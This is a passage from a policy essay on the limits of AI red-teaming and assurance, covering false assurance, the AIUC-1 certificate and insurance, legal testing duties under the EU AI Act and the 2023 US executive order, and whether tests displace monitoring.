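The technical half of this argument is sound and agrees with the limits on absence claims described earlier. The half about persuasion is harder to assess, because it rests on what companies announced, not on what their audiences believed. The software analogy also partly weakens the argument. A test that falls short of a guarantee misleads only people who treat it as one, and people reasonably depend every day on programs that nobody has tested exhaustively, because they can also consider a program's track record and its maker's ability to repair it.

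CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) says that people often take false assurance from tests. The claim is plausible, and CSET had just brought together testers, academics and officials, but it is based on observation rather than measurement.

To measure false assurance, researchers could describe the retailer's assistant to randomly chosen buyers. Some would see no label, some would see "independently red-teamed", and some would see the label with a sentence about what the testers covered. All of them would estimate how likely the assistant is to leak an address, which the testers checked, and how reliable its advice about a faulty heater is, which they didn't. If the label alone raised confidence in the heater advice, buyers would be inferring more than the test supports. If the added sentence removed that effect, better summaries would fix most of the problem.

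The critics discussed here rely on fieldwork, case studies and argument, not on experiments of this kind, so their claim about readers is believable but unmeasured. Professional buyers may discount a label that ordinary customers take at face value. The reverse may also happen if the buyers mainly need a document for their files.

### Certificates and insurance

A certificate turns test results into a formal claim that a buyer can act on. One example is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that combines attacks with an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025.

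Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's listing for companies that want the certificate, describes 51 requirements with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. They fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Auditors test the agent and review the company's operational controls every year, and technical tests continue at least quarterly. According to ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by a certified maker of voice AI, the tests include thousands of simulated attacks, and the controls depend on what each agent can do.

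This is more than most penetration tests offer. The attacks are repeated, so a later round may catch a flaw that a new model version introduced, and the audit checks for things that no attack would reveal, such as whether anybody monitors the agent. The usual limits still apply. If 3,000 independent simulated attacks on the retailer's assistant all failed, the upper bound on the success rate of such attacks would be about 0.1%. If those attacks were split evenly among ten kinds, each kind would have 300 attempts and a bound of about 1%. If the model's supplier released a new version the day after a quarterly test, customers could use an untested assistant for three months.

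BSI, which audits the operational controls for the AIUC-1 certificate, advertises it as helping companies demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". *AIUC-1 Certification*, from Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents, states that the certificate covers a specific product scope and lasts 12 months, with testing every three months. A reader who saw only BSI's sentence would not learn that the certificate is limited in scope and expires.

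Whether an agent is reliable enough also depends on the deployment. One that is reliable enough to answer questions about kettles may not be reliable enough to approve loans. Because half the controls are optional, two certified agents may not have met the same ones. Simulated attacks can't establish an agent's effect on jobs or public debate, so the heading "society" needs particular care.

A buyer should also look at each party's role in certification. Schellman, AIUC's first accredited auditor, describes a four-to-eight-week process in which AIUC's team helps the company close gaps. That help probably makes products safer. But AIUC created the standard and presumably wants companies to obtain the certificate, so it matters a great deal whether an outside auditor is willing to refuse one. ElevenLabs describes itself as a technical contributor as well as a certificate holder. Industry experts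 commonly help to write standards, partly because few other people know the subject, but this dual role is another reason to ask for the findings as well as the certificate.

The claims are becoming more ambitious. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, partnered with AIUC on a further certification. The partners say it provides the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. Accountants have long experience of deciding what evidence supports a formal opinion, which could make the certification more rigorous. But business risk differs from risk to the public, because the assistant's bad advice can harm a customer without costing the retailer anything if the customer blames himself.

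Insurance may correct some of these weaknesses. ElevenLabs says it was the first voice AI company to earn the certificate together with AI insurance. An insurer that has to pay for improper refunds wants accurate tests, because it loses money if they make the product look safer than it is. Over time, it could also use its claims records to check whether certified agents fail less often. But this incentive covers only harms that lead to claims, and growing emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely would. Insurance can also make the insured company less careful, since someone else bears part of the loss.

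A certificate mostly saves time in procurement. A business customer of the retailer can skip a long questionnaire, but still needs to know whether the certificate covers the version of the assistant the customer will use, with the same tools and permissions, and which optional controls the auditors examined.

### Legal duties to test

The Council of the EU adopted the European Union's AI Act on May 21, 2024. According to Singh and colleagues, the adopted text requires developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to disclose the measures they have taken for adversarial testing as part of evaluating the model.

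That duty falls on the model's developer. The retailer's supplier could fully meet it without anyone testing the refund tool, the order lookup or the filter. The retailer could then truthfully tell customers that its assistant runs on a model tested under EU law, but they could not conclude anything about refunds from that statement.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mentioned red-teaming eight times and required some developers to share their results with the government. Feffer and colleagues complained that the order's definition of red-teaming left open who should do the testing, with what resources, and how they should report and manage the risks they found. A company could therefore have complied by running a weak test. President Trump's administration rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

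The keyword lists in Ren and colleagues' interviews show the opposite problem. The requirement was so specific that testers checked the list and had little reason to look further. Lawmakers can reduce both problems by specifying the evidence a company must produce, such as the number of independent attempts and which systems were excluded, while leaving testers free to choose their attacks.

| Arrangement | What the testing covers | What a pass is meant to show |
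|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent, attacked at least quarterly, and the company's controls, audited yearly | That the agent is safe, secure and reliable enough for business use, in BSI's description |
| AICPA and AIUC certification | Business risk from AI systems and agents | That the company has had a comprehensive, independent review, in the partners' description |
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | That the developer has met its duty to disclose adversarial testing |
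| Keyword checks in Ren and colleagues' interviews | Whether a system reproduces listed terms | That the system obeys content rules |

### Whether tests replace other safeguards

Defenders of bounded tests say that they are better than no test, and that an honest report of three flaws lets a company fix them. They are right as long as the company keeps its other protections. Suppose that without any protection the retailer's assistant would pay out 100 improper refunds a month. Monitoring the payment log would catch 80 of them, and a test before launch would lead to repairs that prevent half.

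| What the retailer does | Improper refunds that get through |
|---|---|
| Monitoring, no test | 20 |
| Test and monitoring | 10 |
| Test, no monitoring | 50 |

The test halves the losses if the retailer keeps monitoring. If the retailer stops because the assistant has "passed", it loses more than twice as much as it would have without the test. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that monitoring catches the same share of refunds with or without the repairs. The example shows only that a test's value depends on what people do after reading the result.

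There is little evidence that tests have displaced other safeguards in this way. In all six of Feffer and colleagues' cases, developers used red-teaming alongside other evaluations of the model, such as toxicity scores, human ratings and question-answering benchmarks. Those evaluations also mostly examined the model's output, so the cases don't show whether anyone skipped an impact assessment or gave less attention to complaints.

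One of Ren and colleagues' participants described the opposite of displacement. His company was testing an AI therapy product with real people, and when a user showed signs of serious distress, the team brought in a human counsellor. The company believed that the test needed its own protections and that it had a duty to look after the users who helped with it.

Testing may also displace regulation, but this is harder to detect. Friedler and colleagues warn that red-teaming doesn't make up for missing regulation, such as enforceable rights or a public say in how companies use AI. To show that testing caused the gap, a researcher would need to find a rule that lawmakers dropped or weakened because companies had promised to test. Such evidence is hard to find because lawmakers have many reasons for not passing a rule, and few of those reasons are recorded.

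The critics' recommendations mostly accept the defenders' point. Friedler and colleagues want companies to assign staff and money for repairs before an exercise begins, and to state which harms it can't assess. CSET suggests releasing a product to a small group of users first to learn how people use it. It also discusses making AI companies liable for the harm their models cause, which would give them a reason to test for harm to people and not only for publicity. But CSET cautions that the harm from a model's output is hard to quantify, and that liability might not make companies more open about their tests.
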